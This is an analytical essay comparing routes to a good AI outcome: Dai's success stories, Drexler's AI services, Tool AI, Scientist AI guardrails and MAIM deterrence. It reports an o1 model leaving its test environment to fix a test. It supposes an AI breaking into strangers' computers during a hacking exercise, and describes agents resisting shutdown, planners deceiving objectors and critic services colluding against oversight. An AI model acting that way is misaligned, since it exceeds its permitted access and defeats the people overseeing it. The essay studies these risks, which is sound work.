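# Paths to a good AI outcome missing from the 2019 list of AI safety success stories

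## What does the 2019 list of success stories contain, and what did it leave out?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. People in the field broadly agree on what they want to avoid, above all a future in which AI systems more capable than humans pursue goals that no human chose. They agree much less on what success would look like. One researcher may hope to build a single machine that looks after the world permanently, another may want obedient assistants for everyone, and a third may want governments to hold the technology back until someone understands it.

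In *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing about AI strategy since 2004, observed that safety researchers often say they want to build safe and efficient AI but do not always mean the same thing by it. Dai asked for their "success stories", scenarios in which a line of safety research helps bring about a good outcome. Anyone who knows the story behind a research programme can see what the work is for and compare its ambition and difficulty with those of other programmes. The post describes five such stories and compares them in a table of seven rows. Readers of the forum LessWrong later voted it among the best posts of its year, and it was printed in "Failure", a volume of the essay collection announced in *Book Launch: The Engines of Cognition*.

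Several routes that people now advocate don't clearly fit any of the five types in the 2019 list. They include networks of bounded AI services, a balance of power among many AIs, technology that favours defence over attack, AI tools for reasoning and negotiation, and international agreements to halt or slow AI development. Others would enhance human minds or upload them, which means running a copy of a particular person's mind on a computer. Whether any of these routes is new depends on how the five types are defined and what the table compares.

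Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mustafa Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its designers or users intend, though definitions vary. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but most current research deals only with behaviour because scientists know so little about what goals or values today's systems have. The distinction between behaviour and values matters for the 2019 list because a limited AI that searches for new drugs may only need to behave as intended, while a machine that governs the world should have the right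 values.

### The five types

A Sovereign Singleton is an autonomous AI of superhuman intelligence that takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. The designers might specify those values indirectly, by programming the AI to work out what people would want if they knew more. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, but in Dai's type the singleton is an AI. It could end wars, allocate resources and stop anyone from building a rival, with nobody giving it orders. An older name for such a machine is Friendly AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, planned to build one around 2013, as Dai recalled in *Relitigating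 the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

A Pivotal Tool has much less independence. It is either an oracle, which only answers questions, or a task AGI, which carries out orders of limited scope. Its owners use it for a pivotal act, a limited action that decisively changes the chance of a good outcome, and then it stops and waits for further instructions. A common example is an order to destroy the chips that rival projects would need to train their own AI. Such a machine might be easier to make safe, though *Task AGI*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes the improvement as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". According to the entry, the machine can check with its users when an order is ambiguous, and its designers can limit its power to what the task requires. Describing to a machine what counts as curing cancer, without killing the patients, may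 also be simpler than describing everything that people value.

The third type, the Corrigible Contender, doesn't need a lead over anyone. An AI is corrigible if it lets its users correct, redirect or shut it down. Dai's Corrigible Contender has no long-term preferences of its own and acts on the short-term preferences of some person or group, as it understands them. Many such AIs may exist, each serving different people. The story succeeds if they can compete effectively with one another and with any unaligned AI for resources and eventually for influence over the whole future. For example, a small country might own one that manages its budget, bargains with foreign AIs and guards its networks as well as any rival could, while its ministers can overrule it at any time.

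In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the world powers agree to limit the development or deployment of AI, which gives safety researchers more time to work out how to build AI that is both very capable and very safe. Meanwhile, people use limited, relatively safe AIs to improve life, for example by finding medical treatments, even though much more capable systems could be built. Dai credited the idea to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who described a somewhat different version in the comments. Shah emphasized AI that follows human norms and speeds up progress while people stay in charge. He thought the story might or might not need global coordination, depending on how easy it is to build powerful unaligned AI.

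The Research Assistant is the most modest of the five. A project with a small lead over its competitors widens it by building AI to help with its research, on safety or on capability. The assistant could be an oracle, an imitation of a human researcher, or even a narrow system that earns money to pay for computing power and staff. A laboratory a few months ahead might use its AI to check safety arguments that its staff would need years to check. Dai presented this type as a way to reach one of the other, "more definitive" stories.

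### The comparison table

Dai compared the types on seven properties.

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Ambition and difficulty of the safety work | Very High | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Degree of reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
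| Capability lead needed over competing agents | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Room to give up capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Strong global coordination assumed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Controlled access to the aligned AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Autonomy means the AI acts without a human in the loop, that is, without a person directing or approving what it does. The row on ambition and difficulty rates the safety problems researchers would have to solve before the story could come true.

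Reliance on human safety measures how much a story depends on the humans themselves being safe, which means having good judgement, resisting temptation and coping with powers that nobody has held before. Dai had worried in earlier writing that AI could put people in situations so new that their moral ideas no longer apply, or could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. People who command a powerful AI might also abuse their power. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* gives the example of them declaring themselves God-Emperors, and appointing overseers helps only if the overseers can resist the same temptation. This danger falls mainly in the development phase for a sovereign AI but lasts as long as anyone uses a task AGI, so Dai rates the Sovereign Singleton Low and the Pivotal Tool High.

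The rows on capability are related, because safety measures often make an AI less capable than an unsafe one built with the same resources. The builders of a Sovereign Singleton can accept this loss, because in that story they already have a large lead, and no competitors remain after the takeover. A Corrigible Contender has no such lead, so any capability its owners give up for safety helps a less careful rival. This explained to Dai why people who work towards contenders care more about limiting the loss than people who work towards singletons do, even though the singleton stories seem to require the bigger advantage.

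Strong global coordination means coordination to prevent unaligned competitors from arising, and only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver assumes it. Controlled access means only a small number of people can use the aligned AI.

Based on these entries, the Research Assistant looks like the best option because it has low difficulty and requires only a small lead. Dai reached that conclusion, then asked whether it was justified. Part of the advantage comes from defining the Research Assistant as a stepping stone, which does not have to meet the conditions of the story it leads to. Dai also found the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver very attractive, "if only strong global coordination could be achieved".

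All of these entries are judgements. Dai called the grades for difficulty and for human safety subjective and invited disagreement, and the AI researcher David Krueger disputed three entries. Krueger would have given the Pivotal Tool a low reliance on human safety, because he pictured highly competent and cautious people building it and immediately using it to prevent later trouble. Another commenter replied that this confuses how likely human failings are to cause harm with how much the story depends on their absence. That seems right, since a tool that is safe because careful people use it still depends on their care. Krueger also doubted that a sovereign AI requires controlled access. He thought this depended on whether a method for aligning an AI with one user would soon lead to a method for many users. Finally, he said the interim systems sounded like AI trained by reward in separate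 episodes, which he would class as medium autonomy.

Another reader proposed lowering the Corrigible Contender's reliance on human safety from High to Medium, interpreting the AI as following what its users would prefer on reflection, not simply what they ask for. Counting Shah's view of coordination, readers questioned at least five of the 35 cells, including two in the row on human safety. Nobody settled what that row covers, so a difference between two stories there is weaker evidence than a difference in, say, the capability lead they need.

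### What the list left out

Dai named three omissions. He left out two of them, the Sovereign Contender and the Corrigible Singleton, for lack of space, because they were straightforward recombinations of types already in the table. A Sovereign Contender would be an autonomous AI with its own values that competes with others like it. A Corrigible Singleton would take orders from its users and have no effective rival.

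The remaining omission is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the model Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which general capability comes from a collection of bounded services rather than one agent. Dai gave two reasons for leaving it out. CAIS was hard to picture clearly enough as a success story to fill in its column, and Dai was unsure whether any safety researcher was aiming for it. Whether CAIS had advocates in 2019 may have no bearing on its merits. The difficulty of filling in the column may come from the rows as much as from CAIS, because questions such as how autonomous an AI is, or how large a lead it needs, fit a story with one central AI much better than one with thousands of services.

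The five stories were common ones that Dai had heard over the years, and Dai asked readers to suggest more stories and more dimensions for comparing them. One commenter, drafting a summary for an alignment research newsletter, said the post did not cover every possibility.

The omissions follow a pattern, though, as every story is named after a kind of AI. One commenter found this confusing, because "Sovereign Singleton" could mean the machine alone or the machine together with everything else that has to go right. *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?*, a question posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, took the complaint further. It sought a framework for the technological, political and social paths by which civilisation might survive AI, and found that Dai's post dealt mostly with the form the AI would take.

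In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, an agreement among world powers keeps people safe, but the story is named after the software that cures diseases in the meantime, and the agreement appears only as a "Yes" in one row. Routes that rely mainly on treaties, better defences or more capable humans fit the list even less well, because they have no AI to name the story after and no obvious entry for its autonomy. Dai left them out partly because the list was meant to show what AI safety research was for, and these routes might succeed with little of it. Dai had already considered such routes, though. According to Dai's 2025 post, Dai urged the future Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2004 to look into raising human intelligence as an alternative to building Friendly AI. The 2025 post also favours pausing or slowing AI development. Neither idea has its own type on the 2019 list.

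### A test for the missing routes

One can test whether a route is new by filling in a column for it and comparing that column with Dai's five. If the route has the same row values as an existing type, it is a match, meaning a new name or a more detailed plan for something already on the list. If all its values occur in the table but no existing type has them together, it is a recombination. If its success depends on something that no row records, it has a missing property. The check for a missing property is necessary even when two columns agree, because two stories can share all seven values and still work for different reasons. A cell that nobody can sensibly fill in suggests that the route's success depends on something outside the table.

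The Sovereign Contender is a good test case because Dai had already classed it as a recombination. In this scenario, several AIs each rule a territory according to their own specification of values, which one commenter thought could result from gradual AI progress. Each AI would act on its own, need a full specification of values and depend little on its subjects' good judgement. That gives High autonomy, Very High difficulty and Low reliance on human safety, as for the Sovereign Singleton. None of the AIs needs a lead over the others, none is able to give up capability for safety, and no small group holds the only aligned AI. The values for these three criteria are therefore None, No and No, as for the Corrigible Contender. Neither the Sovereign Singleton nor the Corrigible Contender assumes strong global coordination, so the Sovereign Contender does not either. The entry for controlled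 access is debatable, because access to an AI that takes orders from nobody means little, but Yes and No both already occur in the table.

No row records whether rival sovereigns would live in peace or fight, though this would matter a great deal to anyone living under them. But the same question applies to the Corrigible Contender, and neither story depends on the answer. As Dai framed them, both require only that the AI compete well. A route that relied on a stable balance among the competitors would be a different case. The Sovereign Contender is therefore a recombination, as Dai also held.

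Recombination is also the easiest result to get. The rows allow 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,296 possible columns, based on the number of distinct values in each, and the five types fill only five of them. Many of the others would make no sense as stories, but some would, and a route that matches one of those may be a story that nobody had told in 2019. Recombination shows only that Dai's rows are enough to describe the route. A missing property is stronger evidence that the list needs a new category, provided that the route depends on that property and its advocates have not merely mentioned it. Small differences in the row on human safety should count for little, since Krueger and Dai differed by two grades on the Pivotal Tool.

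## Could many bounded AI services replace a general AI agent?

Dai found comprehensive AI services hard to picture as a success story, partly because Drexler was arguing against a view of advanced AI that many other stories relied on. In that view, superintelligence arrives as a single rational agent with its own goals, and the outcome depends on whether those goals are the right ones. Drexler, an engineer known for earlier work on nanotechnology, thought this view came from idealized models of human decision-makers and fitted poorly with how people build and use AI.

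He proposed that society could have superintelligent capability in every field without building such an agent. The proposal is partly a forecast of how AI will develop and partly advice on how to develop it. The advice could be right even if the forecast is wrong, because services might be safer than agents in a world where most customers prefer agents.

### From one service to general capability

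The basic unit is a service, an AI system that does something "in bounded time with bounded resources", as Drexler put it in a 2018 talk. Its result is also bounded. His favourite example is machine translation, which takes in one string of characters and returns another. Translating a chemistry textbook might require a lot of knowledge about chemistry, and translating a novel might require a lot of knowledge about human motives. The system could be better at both than any person, but it has no further goal once it has returned the text.

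To show that this scales to superintelligence, Drexler used two ideas from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival and more resources, which is why many researchers expect a superintelligent agent to resist shutdown. Drexler pointed out that instrumental convergence applies to goals about the indefinite future. By the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system could instead have the goal of translating one sentence, and such a system would only waste effort by seizing resources.

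Some services are agents. A self-driving car, for example, plans and acts in the world, and Drexler readily called it an agent. But he thought people could do without agents that have broad, open-ended goals.

A single product can also combine several services. A car that talks to its passengers, for example, has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Some services only choose and coordinate other services.

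AI research can be divided into tasks in the same way. A researcher picks a problem, defines a range of possible designs, writes down a measure of success and runs an optimization method to find a design that scores well. AI could eventually take over each of these steps. By 2017, AI systems were already finding better neural network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what to search. As automation spreads, better components speed up research into the next ones. Progress could be as fast as in the "intelligence explosion" of older theories, but it would happen across a whole technology, and no single system would have to rewrite itself.

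General capability then comes from a service that develops new services. When somebody brings a task that nobody has automated, it trains a new system or combines existing ones. In the limit, the collection can do anything a general agent could do, so "comprehensive" is the counterpart of "general" in AGI. Drexler compared the collection to the global economy, which also solves a wide range of problems without having a will of its own.

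### Designing a drug with services

Drexler took biomedical research as a test case because other researchers had used it to show how dangerous an agent could be. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had described a superintelligence that, when ordered to cure cancer, steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments.

Suppose instead that a health ministry wants a drug for a lung tumour that resists existing treatments. Officials and doctors choose the disease, the budget and the side effects they would accept. One service models how the tumour grows and suggests proteins that a drug could block. Several others compete to propose molecules, and critics check them for signs of toxicity. Laboratory services make and test the best candidates. A management service compares the results and drafts a few plans, each with its cost, likely benefit and risk to patients. A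 committee picks one. Regulators decide whether trials in humans can begin, and patients are free to refuse to take part.

Nobody in this scenario has to define human welfare for a machine. The law already requires human oversight of much of this work, especially experiments on living subjects and clinical treatment, and Drexler treats oversight as part of the job. AI could make oversight easier. A model trained on large collections of writing and video to predict what people would approve of could flag the parts of a plan that people would probably object to, so the committee would not have to study every detail.

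Drexler expected people to keep making the highest-level decisions. He thought machines would take over some fast decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, because a human would be too slow, but strategic decisions allow more time. He argued that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can benefit from its judgement without giving up their authority.

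### Where the safety would come from

Part of the safety comes from the bounded tasks themselves. Drexler challenged the common assumption that stronger optimization makes an AI more dangerous. He argued that optimizing a system for a narrow task, while penalizing it for the resources it uses, removes whatever doesn't help with the task. Shah, in a summary of the report, compared this to optimizing a vehicle for speed, which produces a racing car that would make a poor bus. The argument doesn't cover harmful shortcuts, which may be very useful for the task.

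Developers can also freeze a finished service and test it before release, because it need not go on learning. They can decide what information it receives, what it remembers and which other services it may call. This lets them work out roughly what it could know, even if they don't understand its internal workings. Shah was not fully convinced, because the usual worry is about systems that learn or plan while running, and even a frozen system can do this if it can write to an external memory.

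Services could also check one another, though superintelligent critics might conspire with the systems they are meant to criticize. According to Drexler, collusion is easier among a few similar actors that deal with one another repeatedly and can see one another's moves. He would instead use many proposers and critics that have different training, information and objectives, and no memory of earlier problems. A conspiracy would then fail if any one critic exposed it, so by this argument adding more untrusted components can make the whole system more trustworthy.

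That seems right if the components are diverse. But copies of one model share their training and perhaps their blind spots, and telling one copy to act as a critic may not change this. Using copies is also cheaper than building a second model, so developers have a reason to forgo the diversity the argument depends on.

Drexler didn't claim that CAIS would be safe by default. The risks he listed include malicious users, addictive services that please the people they harm, and groups of services that start to behave like an agent although nobody designed them to.

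### Would agents outcompete services?

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case against relying on tools. In this essay, a tool AI only supplies information, and people take all the actions. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Gwern argues that such tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

One count is economic. If a human takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

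1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, however good its software gets. The human may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first improved on the program's choices. From around 2007, games increasingly turned on human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

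The formula is a problem for Drexler's view that strategy leaves time for people. Suppose the search for a drug takes nine months and the committee takes one. Removing the committee would save a tenth of the time. If AI then cuts the search to a week, the committee takes up about four-fifths of the total, and the pressure to remove it is much greater. Clinical trials would slow the drug down anyway, but a software company has no equivalent step.

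Gwern also argues that agents have an advantage in intelligence, because an AI that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. For example, a drug model that orders tests of the molecules whose effects it predicts with the least certainty will usually learn more than one that only studies a fixed list. Gwern adds a short proof based on the fact that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. It concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is useless.

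This proof shows the value of taking actions but not of having long-term goals. Choosing the next molecule to test, with a limit of a hundred tests, is a bounded task that a service in CAIS could do. Gwern's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI confined to giving advice than against Drexler's model.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) criticized the model itself. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, thought it faced a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his commentary, Ngo relied on a general impression of Drexler's ideas that he kept revising, and he couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands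 ideas and one that writes essays. Different tasks also use many of the same abilities, so merging the services that need them would be efficient.

Shah reached a similar view from the history of machine learning. Systems trained end to end, as a single piece, had overtaken systems engineers designed in parts, first in computer vision and then in language. Shah expected services to arrive first, but he expected a single agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

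Drexler replied that specialists usually beat generalists and that end-to-end training can produce a service as easily as anything else. He also argued that a single agent would have to do all the same work internally, and that putting the work inside one opaque system doesn't make it simpler.

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the arrival of large language models, and conceded part of his argument. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but a single model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened, but didn't refute, the argument that one general system would be too complex, and general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. He also warned that models trained to imitate people could readily imitate dangerous people. But he kept the core of his services model. Developers still use extra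 training and written instructions to fit a general system to a particular job, and he took this as evidence that general ability can support focused roles.

The concession matters more for safety than Drexler allowed. Some of the safety in the 2019 model came from what each service was unable to do, and much of that has gone. A general model working as a translator could also plan a burglary, which a translation-only system could not, and the only safeguards are its training, its instructions and the controls around it.

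### Can bounded parts make an unbounded whole?

If a program runs for an hour and then starts a new copy of itself, each run is bounded but the process never ends. A group of bounded services could also run indefinitely if finishing one task always creates another.

Ngo thought an agent with its own goals was most likely to emerge at the top, in the system that chooses and combines services for each new job. That work takes a broad understanding of the world and perhaps very long-term planning. If the system has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue them. Companies might create such a system without meaning to. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no business reason to keep the executive, and it ends up with one combined system following an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous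 and told Ngo that he considered it more relevant than other threats.

Shah was less worried. He replied that an executive could follow an AI's advice the way a driver follows a route, checking only that the road isn't closed, so the company would lose little speed. Ngo answered that the human would then be doing the job of today's board of directors, and the AI would be the chief executive.

Dai raised a different problem in the discussion under Shah's summary. He asked why a planning service that finishes on time and has no further goals couldn't still answer a request to cure cancer with a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might object, or even one that causes human extinction. Shah accepted that the dangerous subgoals could reappear "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner. He suspected that they would be easier to deal with there, because people can read a plan and can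 ask for one that interprets the request sensibly, but he admitted that he couldn't really explain this intuition. *Tools want to become agents* describes another way dangerous subgoals could enter a plan. A planner that looks for the best use of its owner's resources will find that it is itself one of the most powerful, so the best plan may be to give it more to do.

Drexler proposes organizing AI the way people organize large projects. In this "open agency model", some AI systems generate competing proposals, others criticize them, and separate agents carry out the chosen proposal. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that people choose the proposal, with AI advisers pointing out problems, and that each agent carrying out part of the plan has a fixed budget and limited authority. Human institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way without any one person understanding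 the whole project.

This is a good answer for an organization that wants to stay in control, but it doesn't help with the case Dai worried about, where a hurried builder removes the human review and has the planner write instructions directly for machines. The definition of a service doesn't rule out that builder's system either. Ngo complained that "service" had become as fuzzy as "AGI", and Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

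### If somebody builds the agent anyway

Drexler expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it. Many people want to, and superintelligent services would make it easier. He hoped that by then the world would have had those services for some time and used them to prepare, with AI that tests new agents, watches for dangerous ones and strengthens security generally.

Dai asked where this time would come from, since anyone with access to the services could assemble an agent from them, or use them to design one, almost as soon as they existed. Shah suggested that an agent might take longer because existing methods trained systems to look ahead only over a limited period, and it was unclear how to get one to pursue a goal over a very long time. He agreed, though, that the question was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

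Dai was also unhappy that a report of about 200 pages gave human safety only three short paragraphs. Shah thought additional services could help, for instance by pointing out people's blind spots or predicting how disruptive a new technology would be. Dai doubted that anyone could train them, because there are few past technologies to learn from and they may be a poor guide to new ones. A service good enough at general reasoning to do the job might arrive after many dangerous services that need only narrow technical skill.

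The order of invention may therefore matter more to this route than whether services outperform agents. If protective services come first, a later agent enters a well-defended world, but if they come last, CAIS may just speed up the development of the agent it was meant to make unnecessary.

### Who is aiming for this now?

In 2019 Dai didn't know whether any safety researcher was aiming for CAIS. Several groups now advocate something close to it, usually under the name "Tool AI".

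In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that works on emerging technologies, published AI Pathways, a project made up of a Tool AI scenario and a scenario about decentralized and defensive technology. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts. In the Tool AI scenario, by 2035 powerful systems with limited agency deliver many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. Nearly all the experts preferred such a future, at least in the near term. Someone from the project later explained that people mostly saw it as an interim solution that left open the option of developing AGI later, and might have reacted very differently to a world locked into tools forever. A commenter on the launch post reported that only one of 39 people in a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents, and thought a temporary ban might get more support. Neither group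 is a representative sample, but their answers suggest that support for Tool AI is mainly support for a delay.

*Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who also contributed to Foresight's scenario, is more ambitious. It argues that Tool AI can provide almost everything people want without AGI, and that such systems are probably manageable in principle. It considers the least risky systems to be those that don't combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. That is a stricter limit than Drexler's, since he would allow all three for bounded tasks.

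The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the strictest version in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for their own uncertainty. If a doctor asked whether a drug was toxic, the system would give a probability based on all the theories that fit the evidence, with no goal of influencing what the doctor did next. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a controller would block the action if that chance was too high.

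A Scientist AI used alone faces both of Gwern's objections, because it would be slower than an agent and would have to leave experiments to somebody else. Using it as a guardrail avoids much of this, because people can still use agents for work that needs them. But the guardrail protects only against agents whose owners install it.

### The record to late 2026

Companies now sell their most capable models as agents. The models write and run software, use other programs, and can work in teams on long jobs, with one model dividing up the work among the others. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, laboratories build agents because their users want them. The article also argues that training AI on harder problems makes it more driven, and gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to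 fix a broken test.

Drexler sees the same products as support for his model. The best results increasingly come from systems with many components, and he says that "agentic" work is mostly carrying out tasks, with no independent goals behind it. An agent that repairs software does usually have an assignment and a stopping point. Drexler's forecast has held up well on the structure of the tasks, but Ngo and Shah came closer on the systems that perform them, since one general model now fills roles that the 2019 report would have given to many specialists.

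The o1 case suggests that a bounded task may not be enough, because a system can use broad means to complete a narrow task. Fixing a test is a narrow assignment with a clear end, yet the model left its test environment to do it. Drexler's report cites a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a system could pursue a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

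In a more harmful version, a company might test an AI's hacking skills on a practice network and tell it that everything it can reach is simulated, but somebody has left the network connected to the internet. The AI could then break into a stranger's computers just by carrying out its assignment. It would need no long-term goal, and optimizing it for the task would not remove the behaviour, because the test rewards breaking into systems.

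This imaginary AI is arguably not a service in Drexler's sense, because he wanted bounds on resources and information as well as on the task. A working barrier between the practice network and the internet would prevent the break-in, but then the safety would come from the barrier rather than the bounded assignment. A hacking test is also an unusually harsh case, because the model's task is to attack things, and a translation service has far fewer opportunities to do damage. But for services that can act on the outside world, a bounded assignment gives little protection unless something other than the model's own judgement also limits what the model can reach.

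## Could many AIs and their owners keep one another in check?

Strong rivals can limit what a model can do, as can a barrier around it. In a multipolar world, where power stays divided among many parties after advanced AI arrives, anyone who tried to seize control would have to defeat opponents with similar AI systems. This can seem safer than a singleton, where one party is in charge, because people don't have to trust that party.

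The parties in such a balance could be states that use AI as a source of military and economic power, AIs that each serve an owner (like Dai's Corrigible Contenders), or AIs with goals of their own that leave humans alone because they would lose too much by fighting. These balances would hold for different reasons and leave people with very different lives. A balance among states, for example, could last for centuries with a dictator in charge of each state.

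### States that threaten one another's projects

The best-known proposal for a balance among states is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

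Rivals would have good reason to act. A state with the only superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that made other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would do little to reassure Russia. The project might also produce a superintelligence that nobody controlled, which would endanger allies as well as enemies. For now, rivals also have the means to act. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

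Suppose American spies learn that a Chinese project is using thousands of AIs to design their own successors, with no human researchers involved. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible path to dominance. The United States might begin with covert sabotage, perhaps by corrupting a training run. If the project continued, the United States could move to open cyberattacks, then strikes on the data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. China would have a chance to stop at each step, and it may never start such a project if it foresees all of them.

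When the threat works, every government keeps its independence, and people keep whatever rights their own government allows them. MAIM does not protect citizens whose state turns AI against them. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last forever, but they hope it would hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is. The state must also believe that its rivals have both the ability and the will to respond. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state must care how the two compare.

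MIRI considers fully automated research a poor red line because AI takes over research gradually. If AI does 60% of a laboratory's work one year and 70% the next, a rival can't easily justify attacking on any particular day, and once AI does all the work, the rival may have little time left to act. Inspections would help, but the argument for them looks circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to threaten it.

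Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers who discover damage can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly, though MIRI admits that the sample is small. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that hopes to dominate the world may put up with it, and its rivals will have to threaten something worse, which makes a wider war more likely.

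Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. A state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

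Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They argue that red lines are unclear, visibility is limited, and a victim may not know who attacked or be able to retaliate. The points about attribution and retaliation are weak, because MAIM relies on stopping a project, which an anonymous saboteur can do, rather than on avenging an attack. Limited visibility is a more serious problem. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes, so they could miss a breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but the dangers can still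 make MAIM fail.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Under MAIM, states are therefore supposed to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But weak security that lets a rival government sabotage a model may also let criminals steal it.

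Some analysts would rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres, although this depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

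### AIs that each serve an owner

In the Corrigible Contender story, owners use their AIs to keep one another in check. If one owner orders an AI to rob or conquer the others, the other owners' AIs detect the attempt and resist it. The owners don't need a treaty, but each needs an AI good enough to defend them against the others.

The benefits of this balance go to the AIs' owners. Someone with a capable, obedient AI keeps their property and a say in what happens next, while someone without one depends on the goodwill of others or on a government that has such an AI. Access to AI therefore matters as much as alignment. If five companies own all the best systems, the balance protects those companies from one another but gives their customers no protection beyond the terms of service.

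Obedient AIs don't make their owners peaceful either. A corrigible AI will fight its owner's wars, though it might find ways to avoid them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which each country gives its AIs its own values or leaves the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs then resolve conflicts through economic bargaining. But this happens only after the United States and China have agreed to regulate AI together and AIs at the level of top human experts have spent about a decade on alignment. AIs built during a race might bargain much less well.

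### Trading with AIs that have goals of their own

If alignment fails, the world may contain AIs with goals no human chose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving such AIs legal rights to keep the peace with them. The AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. The argument is about AIs that could do enormous damage but couldn't be sure of defeating humanity.

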